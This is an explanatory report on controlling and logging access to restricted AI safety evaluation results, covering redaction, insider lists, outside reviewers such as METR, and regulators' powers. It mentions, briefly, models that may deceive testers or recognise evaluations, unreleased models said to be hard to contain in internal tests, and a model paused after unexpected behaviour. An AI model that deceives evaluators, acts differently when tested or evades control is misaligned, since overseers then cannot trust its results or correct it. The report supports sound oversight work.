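# Who can see AI safety evaluation results: access controls, access logs and insider lists

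## Which evaluation results are sensitive, and to whom

Companies that build large AI models run tests, called evaluations, for behaviour that could cause serious harm, and they keep some of the results to themselves. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do for someone who wanted to misuse it, such as whether it can help a person with basic training make a biological weapon, or break into a well-defended network without human help. An alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving its supervisors or cheating on a task.

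An evaluation result is everything a safety test produces: scores, transcripts, analysis and the conclusion that staff draw from them. A restricted result is one that only named people or groups may see. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to an organisation's non-public information, and the word implies no wrongdoing. Developers have published a fair amount about what they test and who approves a release, but very little about who inside the company may open a result or who has done so.

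### From test run to system card

A small specialist group normally tests whether an unreleased model can break into a hardened computer system. At OpenAI, research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, according to a company statement in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI made the statement to deny a press report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which did this work. Testers give the model a task in an isolated environment, and software saves a transcript of each attempt, with the instructions, the model's written reasoning, the commands it ran and their output.

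Evaluations quickly produce large numbers of transcripts. After three security incidents during Anthropic's evaluations, the office of US Congressman Greg Casar asked the company which models, dates and types of evaluation were included in the 141,006 runs it had reviewed. Nobody reads that many transcripts line by line, so analysts rely on scoring software. The engineers who maintain the software and the storage can probably open the transcripts too, even if they aren't considered part of the evaluation team.

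Analysts then turn the transcripts into a finding. They have to judge whether a failed attempt reflects a real limit of the model or a badly built test, and whether the safeguards were on at the time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that some developers report only results with safeguards applied. That makes a system look less dangerous than it may prove once users bypass the safeguards.

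More people see the finding once it goes into an internal report. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues and, usually, some trusted outsiders comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. They send the report, the decision and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

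Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group can recommend release, more evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. This arrangement may change, because OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Outsiders can therefore work out only roughly who sees a result before the decision.

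Governments sometimes see results before the public does. Before launching its GPT-5.6 models in 2026, OpenAI showed the US government what they could do and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners.

Evaluation results become public in the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports in two sentences that the company treats all three models in the family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and that none of them reaches that level in AI self-improvement. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarises the cyber tests by reporting that the new model did much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover the risks of its models together, on a separate schedule of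 one every three to six months.

Many results never get that far. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Model 2 was one of them, and the public knows about it because Anthropic chose to describe it. Results can also inform decisions other than release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Decision-makers would then see results months before anyone drafts a system card.

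### What makes a result sensitive

A single result can hold several kinds of sensitive content, and they differ in who could do harm with them and for how long.

Hazardous technical detail is the most obviously sensitive kind of evaluation result. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser and wrote working exploits for them, some for under $50 a run. Attackers could use a transcript containing one of those exploits until the vendor ships a fix and users install it. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed transcripts might also reveal information about specific pathogens. Pathogens can't be patched as software can, so a developer has little reason ever to lift the restriction on such a passage.

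Weaknesses in safeguards are dangerous until they are fixed. Anthropic runs classifiers, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. If this operational gap had become known in January 2026, any of those people could have tried to exploit it, so a test result revealing such a gap would be sensitive while the gap remained open. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August, after it had closed, when disclosure mainly harmed the company's reputation. A method for getting past a filter may stay sensitive longer, because it may also work on other models.

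If test questions end up in later models' training data, a model can score well from memory, and its score no longer measures what the testers intended. A staged scenario has the same problem if the model recognises it as a test. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, raised this kind of concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low deception rates might have reflected awareness of the evaluation. A model can recognise a test that hasn't leaked, though a leak would make this more likely. A leak also permanently spoils the test, so the developer has to write a new one and can't directly compare its scores with those of older models.

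Evaluation files can reveal trade secrets that they don't state explicitly. Some tests record log-probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, and an analyst can use these to infer details of the model's size and architecture. Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to keep proprietary details confidential, including architecture, cost and size. Such details help a competitor while the design is current, probably for a generation or two of models. The public loses nothing if they leak, so the developer's interest is easiest to distinguish from the public's for this kind of content.

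The conclusion of an evaluation can also be sensitive. On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and announced the conclusion and the pause the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The conclusion was confidential for about a day, during which competitors could have learned from a leak that a launch might be delayed. If a company's shares trade publicly, such a conclusion can also move their price.

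Conclusions are also the hardest part of a result to keep secret, because they fit in a sentence and people can pass them on without accessing a file. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described the debates over unreleased models at the two companies. They said that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The article gives no exploit, test question or score. The only evaluation results in it are conclusions, and file permissions alone could hardly have stopped people from sharing them.

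### Who needs to see results anyway

Each restriction also excludes people who might have caught a mistake. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development as very low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined that section using non-public material from the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR objected to the rigour of the argument and the interpretation of some results. A board or regulator that saw only the developer's summary would have had less chance of noticing these problems.

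How much an outsider can check depends on how much detail they get about a result. Charnock and colleagues set out a scale for internal evaluation results. Bare assertions, including yes-or-no statements, are at the bottom. Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals are in the middle. Full internal reports, transcripts of red-teaming (in which testers deliberately attack the model or its safeguards) and analyses of how well the safeguards work are at the top. OpenAI gave METR a bottom-level result when it formally assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. The assurance has some value because a false one would harm OpenAI if it were discovered, but METR still had to take OpenAI's word for it.

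The same doubt applies to published reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi welcomed Anthropic's August 2026 report and thought somewhat better of the company's safety after reading it, presuming that it had not silently left out the worst. Only someone who has seen the unredacted version can check this, and Anthropic relies partly on its own staff to do so. It commits to sharing the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version omits too much for a reader to judge its conclusions.

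Some recipients have a legal claim to evaluation results. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are quarterly by default. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories commit to giving evaluators adequate documentation, which may include earlier results.

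Redaction, the removal of sensitive passages before a wider group sees a document, is the usual compromise. In the public version of its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic cut text that would raise the risk of misuse, or that would expose commercial information without enough public benefit to justify it. Technical employees could read the missing passages, and the company promised to show them to some external reviewers and ask whether the cuts were appropriate. Redaction works well when readers can follow the argument about risk without the hazardous passage, as with a working exploit. It works badly for test questions, because a reviewer has to read them to judge whether a biology test, for example, was hard enough, and the developer wants to keep them from circulating.

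### Four records and an invented example

A developer that restricts a result can keep four kinds of record about it.

| Record | What it is | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | The rules and software that decide who may open a file or system | Who may look? |
| Access log | An automatic record of who opened, copied or changed what, and when | Who did look? |
| Insider list | A list of the people who know a particular piece of confidential information, with when and why each learned it | Who knows? |
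| Attestation | A signed statement by a member of staff about what they saw, did or own | Who says they know? |

Software enforces the access controls and writes the access log, but a person has to compile the insider list. An attestation is reliable only if the person who signs it remembers accurately and is honest.

In a hypothetical case, a developer with 3,000 staff restricts the result of a safety test that one of its unreleased models failed. Of these staff, 200 have authority to read the report, some because they need it for their work and others because they hold a clearance that covers it. The number 200 is realistic, as it matches Anthropic's published minimum for unredacted Risk Reports. The access log shows that 120 people opened the report, and we assume for now that all of them were among the 200.

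The log shows that 120 of the 200 people with access opened the report. Some of the other 80 may still know the result because they were in the meeting where a colleague presented it, and a few of the 120 may have glanced at the title page and closed the file. An engineer with no access might also hear that the launch has slipped and guess why. The number of people who know that the model failed could therefore be lower than 120 or higher than 200, and the company cannot work it out from these two figures.

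## Deciding which staff may see a result

In the invented example, 200 of the developer's 3,000 staff were allowed to read the report on the failed safety test. Somebody had to choose those 200, decide how long their access would last, and plan for someone else needing the report at midnight. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed little about how they make these choices for evaluation results. Much of the public material concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model. The procedure below therefore follows ordinary information-security practice and uses the developers' documents where they are relevant.

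### Classifying the result and naming an owner

Classification means deciding how sensitive the material is. It should start before the test runs, because the software saves transcripts before anyone has read them. The developer gives the test a provisional sensitivity level, and analysts revise it once they know the results.

Assigning an access level to each passage works better than assigning one to the whole file. A report on a failed test might contain a working exploit, the test questions and the conclusion that the model failed. If the developer restricts the whole file as tightly as the exploit requires, the people deciding whether to launch the model either can't read the conclusion or receive the exploit along with it. Staff also have a reason to set levels too high, since colleagues may blame them for a leak but hardly anyone will trace a missed error back to an overly restrictive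 level.

Each result needs an owner, who decides on requests for access and is responsible for the list of readers. The head of the team that ran the test knows best what the file contains but may want to keep an embarrassing result inside the team, so staff whose requests are refused should be able to appeal to someone else.

Assigning ownership of a result to a post is safer than assigning it to a team, because teams change. OpenAI denied having disbanded its Preparedness team in 2026, but The Next Web notes that nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams took responsibility for areas including biology and cybersecurity. After a change like that, someone has to give each old restricted result a new owner.

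### Granting access

Role-based access gives permissions to jobs rather than to individuals. Members of the cyber evaluation team, for example, can open cyber transcripts until they leave the team. The owner doesn't have to decide hundreds of requests individually, and favours and oversights are less likely. The method fails when roles are too broad. "Research engineer" might cover 600 people, of whom only 30 work on evaluations. Role-based access can also miss storage administrators, who can often open every file on a system without holding any role connected with safety tests.

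Granting access by name is more exact and suits a result that only a dozen people should see. But the list goes out of date whenever someone transfers, and somebody has to notice the change.

Need-to-know applies to both methods. Staff must need the result for their current work, and a clearance or a senior post is not enough. This excludes anyone who is merely curious, including executives. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further, but they concern the use of models. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic expects developers to need controls that bind even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. It does not promise to adopt these controls unilaterally.

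The weakness of need-to-know is that the owner of a result has to guess in advance who will need it. An engineer who has seen odd behaviour in one model can't ask for a report on the same behaviour in another if she doesn't know the report exists. The developer can reduce this problem by showing all staff a catalogue of restricted results and their owners, as long as the titles don't reveal the conclusions.

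Two-person approval requires a second person to agree before access takes effect, so one careless or dishonest employee, or one hacked account, cannot add a reader alone. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* reported that the company was implementing two-party controls to protect its models. Under its October 2024 plans, which Anthropic (2026) kept on its policy page, an employee seeking access to model weights would have to respond to a prompt on a hardware authentication device, give a justification and get another employee's approval. The plans also included several clearance levels, data classification and permissions for each role, to protect assets such as training techniques. They were not binding and did not mention evaluation results, but a developer could use the same methods to control access to those results.

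Two-person approval fails when the second person approves requests without checking them, which is likely if requests arrive by the dozen or come from that person's boss. It also doesn't stop someone who was properly given access from talking about the result later.

The rules also have to cover software that reads files. Before Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, it had an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5 review one section. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the model had access to a large part of the internal Slack channels, to confidential documents and to source code. If ordinary staff could question a model with that much access, they could in effect read whatever it can read, including files they don't have permission to open. A model should therefore have no more access than the person using it.

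### Expiry, emergencies and job changes

Every permission should have an end date, so that forgotten ones lapse. Anthropic's 2024 plans allowed only temporary access to weights, with the fewest permissions necessary. For an evaluation result, the natural end date is when the reader's task ends, such as when the release decision is made. A reader's permission can end long before the restriction on the content does. A passage about a pathogen may stay restricted indefinitely, but the biologist who checks it needs access only until the check is done. The drawback of end dates is that some people lose access in the middle of their work, and an owner who tires of renewals may extend everyone's permission for a year.

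Some requests to see a result can't wait for its owner to respond. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model because monitoring had revealed behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed. Staff investigating such a case need the old test results at once, and some of them will probably not be on the access list.

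When someone needs a result urgently, the usual solution is what hospitals call "break-glass" access. The person opens the file without prior approval and states a reason. The system alerts the file's owner and ends the permission after a few hours, and somebody reviews the case afterwards. This works only if people use it rarely enough for the reviewer to look at each case properly.

An exception becomes dangerous when it outlasts its reason or leaves no record. One such exception caused the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters described in the previous section. According to iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a technical setting meant only for Anthropic's employees switched off both blocking and logging, and it also applied to the platforms that outside contractors used. Anthropic could find the affected traffic only by going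 back to the raw transcripts. The case concerned safeguards rather than evaluation results, but the same fault would do harm in a file system, where an emergency permission that suppressed its own log entry could stay open for months without anyone noticing.

When employees change roles, the personnel system should trigger the removal of their old permissions. Managers often have good reason to delay this because the successor still has questions for them. After a few moves, a long-serving employee can hold the permissions of every job they have had.

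Removing access is quick once someone knows it exists. Clubic reports that in April 2026 contractors at a data-labelling firm used a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including, for two weeks, the unreleased Mythos Preview. The access stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it within ninety minutes of learning about it from outside the company. Even after losing access, a former reader still remembers the conclusion and may have kept a copy of the file.

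### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Anthropic publicly promises, in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (effective July 8, 2026), to share final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and minimally redacted ones with all regular-clearance staff. The reports must include the results of capability and alignment evaluations for each model they cover. The promise does not extend to the underlying transcripts, which far fewer people may be able to open.

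Anthropic's earlier rule gave the unredacted report to all regular-clearance staff. The company replaced that rule with the figure of 200, explaining that some information might be both material to the risk assessment and so sensitive that fewer people should see it, especially as the company grew.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act against human interests. Anthropic's earlier practice was to let its internal Stress-Testing Team, and technical employees more broadly, read the report's redacted passages, and it asked the team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). In February 2026, it gave the same groups access to the text redacted from its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

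The new rule sets a minimum number of readers but no method for choosing them, so Anthropic could satisfy its wording with 200 lawyers and managers instead of 200 researchers. Anthropic may redact the version everyone else sees for legal, intellectual property, public safety or privacy reasons. The legal reasons include export controls, which in the United States can depend on a reader's nationality, so a developer may have to exclude an engineer who needs the result.

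Anthropic shares its safety plans more widely than its findings. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get the unredacted Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's safety goals. Anthropic says it does this because many of the goals require people in different departments to work together.

Public knowledge of OpenAI's practice comes largely from a July 2025 Financial Times article, which cited unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The article described "information tenting", which limits employees to projects they have specific clearance for. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that people working on the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI described the changes as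 part of a broader investment in security and denied that a specific incident had prompted them.

OpenAI's tenting policy covers sensitive algorithms and new products, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI thinks it’s being watched*. It isn't specifically about evaluation results, though it would presumably cover tests of a tented model. Unlike file permissions, the policy also restricts conversation. It limits which projects staff may discuss in shared spaces, according to McKay in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

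City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that the restrictions separated even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. They did not stop all talk, since a journalist's sources could describe the debates over unreleased models at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a security standard meant to keep outsiders and staff from stealing model weights. In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the standard must withstand, arguing that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not much affect the level of risk. An access list for evaluation results is unlikely to offer better protection against a skilled and determined employee. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have stricter or looser arrangements.

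### Leaks against errors caught

Anthropic's change of rule raises the question of how many people should see a result. Having more readers increases both the risk of a leak and the chance that someone notices a mistake. A calculation with invented probabilities illustrates how the two compare.

Suppose that each reader has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the result, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* readers in a year is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 2% for 20 readers and 18% for 200. Suppose also that, if the report contains a serious error, each reader has a 1% chance of catching and reporting it. The chance that at least one reader does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 18% for 20 readers and 87% for 200.

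The extra 180 readers raise the chance of a leak by 16 percentage points and the chance of catching an error, if there is one, by 68 points. The benefit of wide access therefore depends on how often reports contain errors. If one report in ten contains a serious error, the extra readers catch one in only about 7% of reports, so wide access is worthwhile only if missing an error does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a leak.

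The benefit of each further reader also shrinks quickly. The 21st reader adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of catching an error and 0.1 to the chance of a leak, while the 201st adds 0.13 and 0.08 respectively. Beyond about 255 readers, each new one raises the chance of a leak more than the chance of detection, even if the report certainly contains an error. If all 3,000 staff could read it, a leak would be 95% likely, yet 500 readers would catch the error 99% of the time. On these figures, a large company that cuts its readers from the whole staff to a few hundred remains almost as likely to catch an error, which supports Anthropic's change of rule.

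However, the calculation assumes that readers act independently, which is doubtful for both leaks and errors. One break-in can expose a result no matter how many people have permission to read it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. Readers may also share a motive to leak. If staff believe that their company is about to release an unsafe model, many become more likely to talk in the same week.

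Readers do not catch errors independently, because colleagues who share training and assumptions tend to overlook the same things. Each of 200 readers may also assume that somebody else has reported the problem. Some errors are omissions that nobody could find by reading the document. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 did not treat the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk, iXBT notes, although their filters were off at the time.

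If Anthropic followed the rule that preceded version 3.4, all its regular-clearance staff could read that report in full. The report still went out with the omission, and with a section on automated research whose conclusion METR (2026) found inadequately supported. Outsiders can't tell whether no employee noticed these problems or some did and could not persuade its authors.

Two changes to the invented figures show how much this matters. The first adds a 5% yearly chance of a break-in that exposes the result regardless of how many readers it has. The second gives each reader a 2% chance of catching any given error in one half of all serious errors and no chance of catching those in the other half, so the average is still 1%.

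| Invented assumption | 20 readers | 200 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, with independent readers | 2% | 18% |
| Leak, with a 5% chance of a break-in added | 7% | 22% |
| Error caught, with independent readers | 18% | 87% |
| Error caught, if half of all errors are invisible to readers | 17% | 49% |

A list of 20 readers is now about three times as safe as a list of 200, down from nine times in the simple calculation. The extra 180 readers raise the chance of catching an error by only 32 percentage points, less than half the increase in the simple calculation.

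### Narrow access or wide access

The case for narrow access is that nobody can take back a leaked exploit or pathogen protocol, whereas a company can correct a mistaken report in the next edition. Narrow access also makes a leak easier to trace, because there are fewer people to ask.

The developer can tightly restrict the dangerous passage and circulate everything else. As with redaction for the public, this works for an exploit but works badly for test questions. A correction in the next edition may also come too late if a mistaken report has already led a company to release a dangerous model.

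The strongest argument for wide access is that only an informed reader can find some errors. When Claude Mythos 5 reviewed its section of the August Risk Report, it judged the text honest overall but made three criticisms, according to iXBT. One passage was more reassuring than the full record allowed, a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and the report left out the most informative incident. Someone with only the public version could not have known about that incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it.

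Wide access probably also makes it harder for authors to slant the findings, because they know that the colleagues who ran the tests will read the report. Readers also need somewhere to raise objections. Anthropic promises its staff anonymous reporting of possible breaches of the policy, a choice of recipients and protection from retaliation.

One objection is that people who may read a report are not the same as people whose job is to review it. Bowman and colleagues had two colleagues, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, review their pilot report, and Anthropic published that review alongside one by METR. Suppose a reviewer with time and a duty to comment has a 20% chance of catching a serious error, against 1% for a casual reader. Ten such reviewers would catch it 89% of the time, slightly more often than 200 casual readers, with a 1% chance of a leak instead of 18%. The 20% is invented,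 like the other figures, and the comparison depends on it. If each reviewer had only a 10% chance, the ten would catch the error 65% of the time, less often than the 200 casual readers, though still with far less risk of a leak.

A small panel depends on who appoints it, because managers who want a launch can pick ten agreeable reviewers far more easily than 200 agreeable readers. Putting outsiders on the panel reduces this risk. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

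The developer in the invented example can combine the two policies. It can keep its 200 readers, move the exploit to an appendix that only a few of them can open, and assign ten of the 200 to review the argument and sign their comments. The other 190 then mainly check whether the ten did their job.

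## Giving auditors, outside evaluators and regulators access

All 200 readers in the invented example work for the company whose model failed the test. A board or a government may want an opinion from someone independent of the team that ran the test, such as an internal auditor who reports to the board, an outside evaluator or a regulator. These people also need to see restricted results, and the developer has less control over how they use them.

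### Reading without taking away

The first safeguard is usually a non-disclosure agreement, in which the recipient promises not to share confidential information. The promise can cover what people remember as well as the files they hold, but it doesn't physically stop anyone from talking. If the wording is broad, the developer can also use the agreement to hold back an unwelcome finding.

A developer can control where people read hazardous material. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a "clean room", in which auditors can examine files but can't remove them. The auditors use a virtual desktop, which displays files that stay on the developer's servers. The clipboard, external drives and screen capture are switched off, and software logs everything the auditors do. They might have to visit a secure room at the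 developer's headquarters to read about a new vulnerability.

Even there, an evaluator can get around a ban on screen capture by photographing the screen with a phone, unless somebody is watching. Supervising sessions addresses this, but the supervisor also sees which transcripts the evaluator opens and can guess what she suspects.

Time limits close an evaluator's account on an agreed date, and query limits cap how much she can request. OpenAI used both when it let Apollo Research inspect the written reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. Query limits hinder bulk copying but also make rare behaviour harder to find. Suppose a model tries to deceive its testers in one transcript out of every 1,000. An evaluator who may read 500 transcripts chosen at random has a 39% chance of seeing an attempt, and she would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

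Most auditors don't need the strictest arrangements for most of what they read. Gomez and colleagues match the method to the type of information:

| Information | Examples | Sensitivity | Recommended access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Low to medium | Ordinary company systems |
| Procedural | Evaluation methods, system documentation | Medium | Ordinary access with a non-disclosure agreement and restricted handling of documents |
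| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Medium to high | Controlled access, interview protocols, supervised review of communications |
| Technical | Evaluation results, logs, model weights | High | Clean room, with limits on time and queries and monitoring of each session |

Different parts of one evaluation can fall into different rows. The method is procedural and the scores are technical. Gomez and colleagues list unredacted red-teaming reports as operational, even though these reports describe specific attacks. Elsewhere they recommend clean rooms for red-teaming logs, which seems safer.

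Auditors need enough evidence to give "reasonable assurance" that a control works. If their access to evidence is restricted, they can give only "limited assurance". For example, METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to reach dangerous capabilities. METR worked from descriptions of the procedure, without the model's weights or direct tests of its own. It could recommend improvements to the method, but it could not confirm what the model was able to do.

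### Access to the model, and time to use it

An evaluator may want to rerun a test as well as read about it, so Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model, information about it and the time available. Their three access levels combine model access with information about the model.

At AL1, which might be enough for a minor update, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, but they get minimal information about how the developer built and tested it. AL2 is for significantly more capable models and adds substantial information and partial access to the model's internal workings. At AL3, evaluators get comprehensive information and can inspect and alter the model's internal states. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 for step-changes in capability, or when a release decision depends on the evaluation. They believe the levels correspond to three standards in the European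 Union's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

Access is of little use to outside evaluators without enough time to use it. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is too short to design new tests or rerun many failed ones, so giving evaluators every transcript would add little scrutiny in that time.

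Charnock and colleagues argue that safeguards from other industries could probably contain the security risks. They suggest accounts that disable themselves, on-site reading rooms and escorts for visitors. They rely mainly on precedent, which shows that such arrangements can work but not how often evaluators leak. The safeguards take up staff time, and a developer may have few people who know how to run them.

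### METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report

METR's review of Anthropic's claims about automated research is an unusually well-documented case of an outsider checking a developer's reasoning. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic gave a small METR team a supplementary document on March 6, 2026, and the two sides could discuss it in a shared Slack channel. The document included an internal review of the risk report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the questions from a staff survey and details of the follow-up. METR also used material from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of another report.

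Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

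Five of the 16 survey participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". But it told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR thought that the survey's title and wording might have biased staff towards low answers, and that research could still accelerate dangerously even if full automation was ruled out.

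METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, so the case doesn't show a developer hiding a dangerous model. But METR could not have judged the risk very low from the evidence in the report. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that, months after release, there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any risky field of science. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more.

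METR finished two versions of the review on April 27. In the original, METR assessed the report as it then stood. In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would make the corrections METR expected. METR therefore dropped its objection about the missing answer, and a minor one about Anthropic's failure to call the assumed improvements "modest". As a result, METR found no problem in the updated summary with how Anthropic presented the evidence, whereas it found a significant one in the original summary. METR recommends the original to readers. It explains the changes in an appendix to the updated version, to preserve a record of the problems it caught.

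Someone with only the public documents could learn from the model's system card that five employees had first answered the survey differently. That person could not discover the missing answer, read the survey's introduction to staff or compare Anthropic's summary of its monitoring with the underlying information. METR made that comparison and found the summary generally consistent with the information it had received. But METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, so it couldn't fully check whether anyone had pressed them to change their minds.

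Under its non-disclosure agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review and, because the process was still a pilot, veto the whole text, but it did neither. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide, and it could have disclosed any redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

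### Judging redactions without revealing them

Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in the section on automated research. Rules on redaction apply only to text that a developer writes and then removes, so they did not cover the missing answer, which had never been in the report. METR also did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the evidence behind its summaries.

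When Anthropic cuts such text from a public Risk Report, it promises to disclose each cut and to try to give a brief reason. The table of contents of its February report, for instance, has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted". An outside reviewer who has read the missing text then publishes an opinion on it without revealing its contents. Anthropic asks reviewers in its policy to describe the general nature and scope of the cuts and to say whether they accept the stated reasons. Reviewers must also judge whether the cuts fairly balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether any missing text matters to their own disagreements with the report.

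A reviewer could write, for example, that Anthropic removed two pages about its monitoring software, that publishing them would help attackers, and that they don't affect her criticism of the staff survey. Readers would then know how much the missing pages matter. METR made a shorter statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It said that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report explicitly noted otherwise.

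A reviewer's public statement is informative only if the reviewer has seen more than the public. Under Anthropic's policy, the company may redact the reviewers' copy only where necessary to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because material is sensitive. Reviewers and their superiors may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewer. The company shares the report with reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days, so reviewers may publish their criticism after the decision it concerns. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the review before the board sees the report.

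A full external review is compulsory only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can make this finding about a report. Anthropic would not have had to commission METR's review under these rules, because it had concluded that Opus 4.6 was well short of the capability threshold.

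The trust can also request an external review at any time. According to Zvi, it had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and he thinks it should next time.

### What governments can ask for

Regulators can demand information that outside evaluators have to negotiate for. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission require a provider of general-purpose models to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. A provider that gives misleading answers risks a fine. If the information is insufficient, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

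The Act requires officials to request only data that are strictly necessary, keep trade secrets and source code confidential, secure the data against intrusion, and delete the data when they no longer need them. It does not specify how the AI Office should record which officials or experts have read a result.

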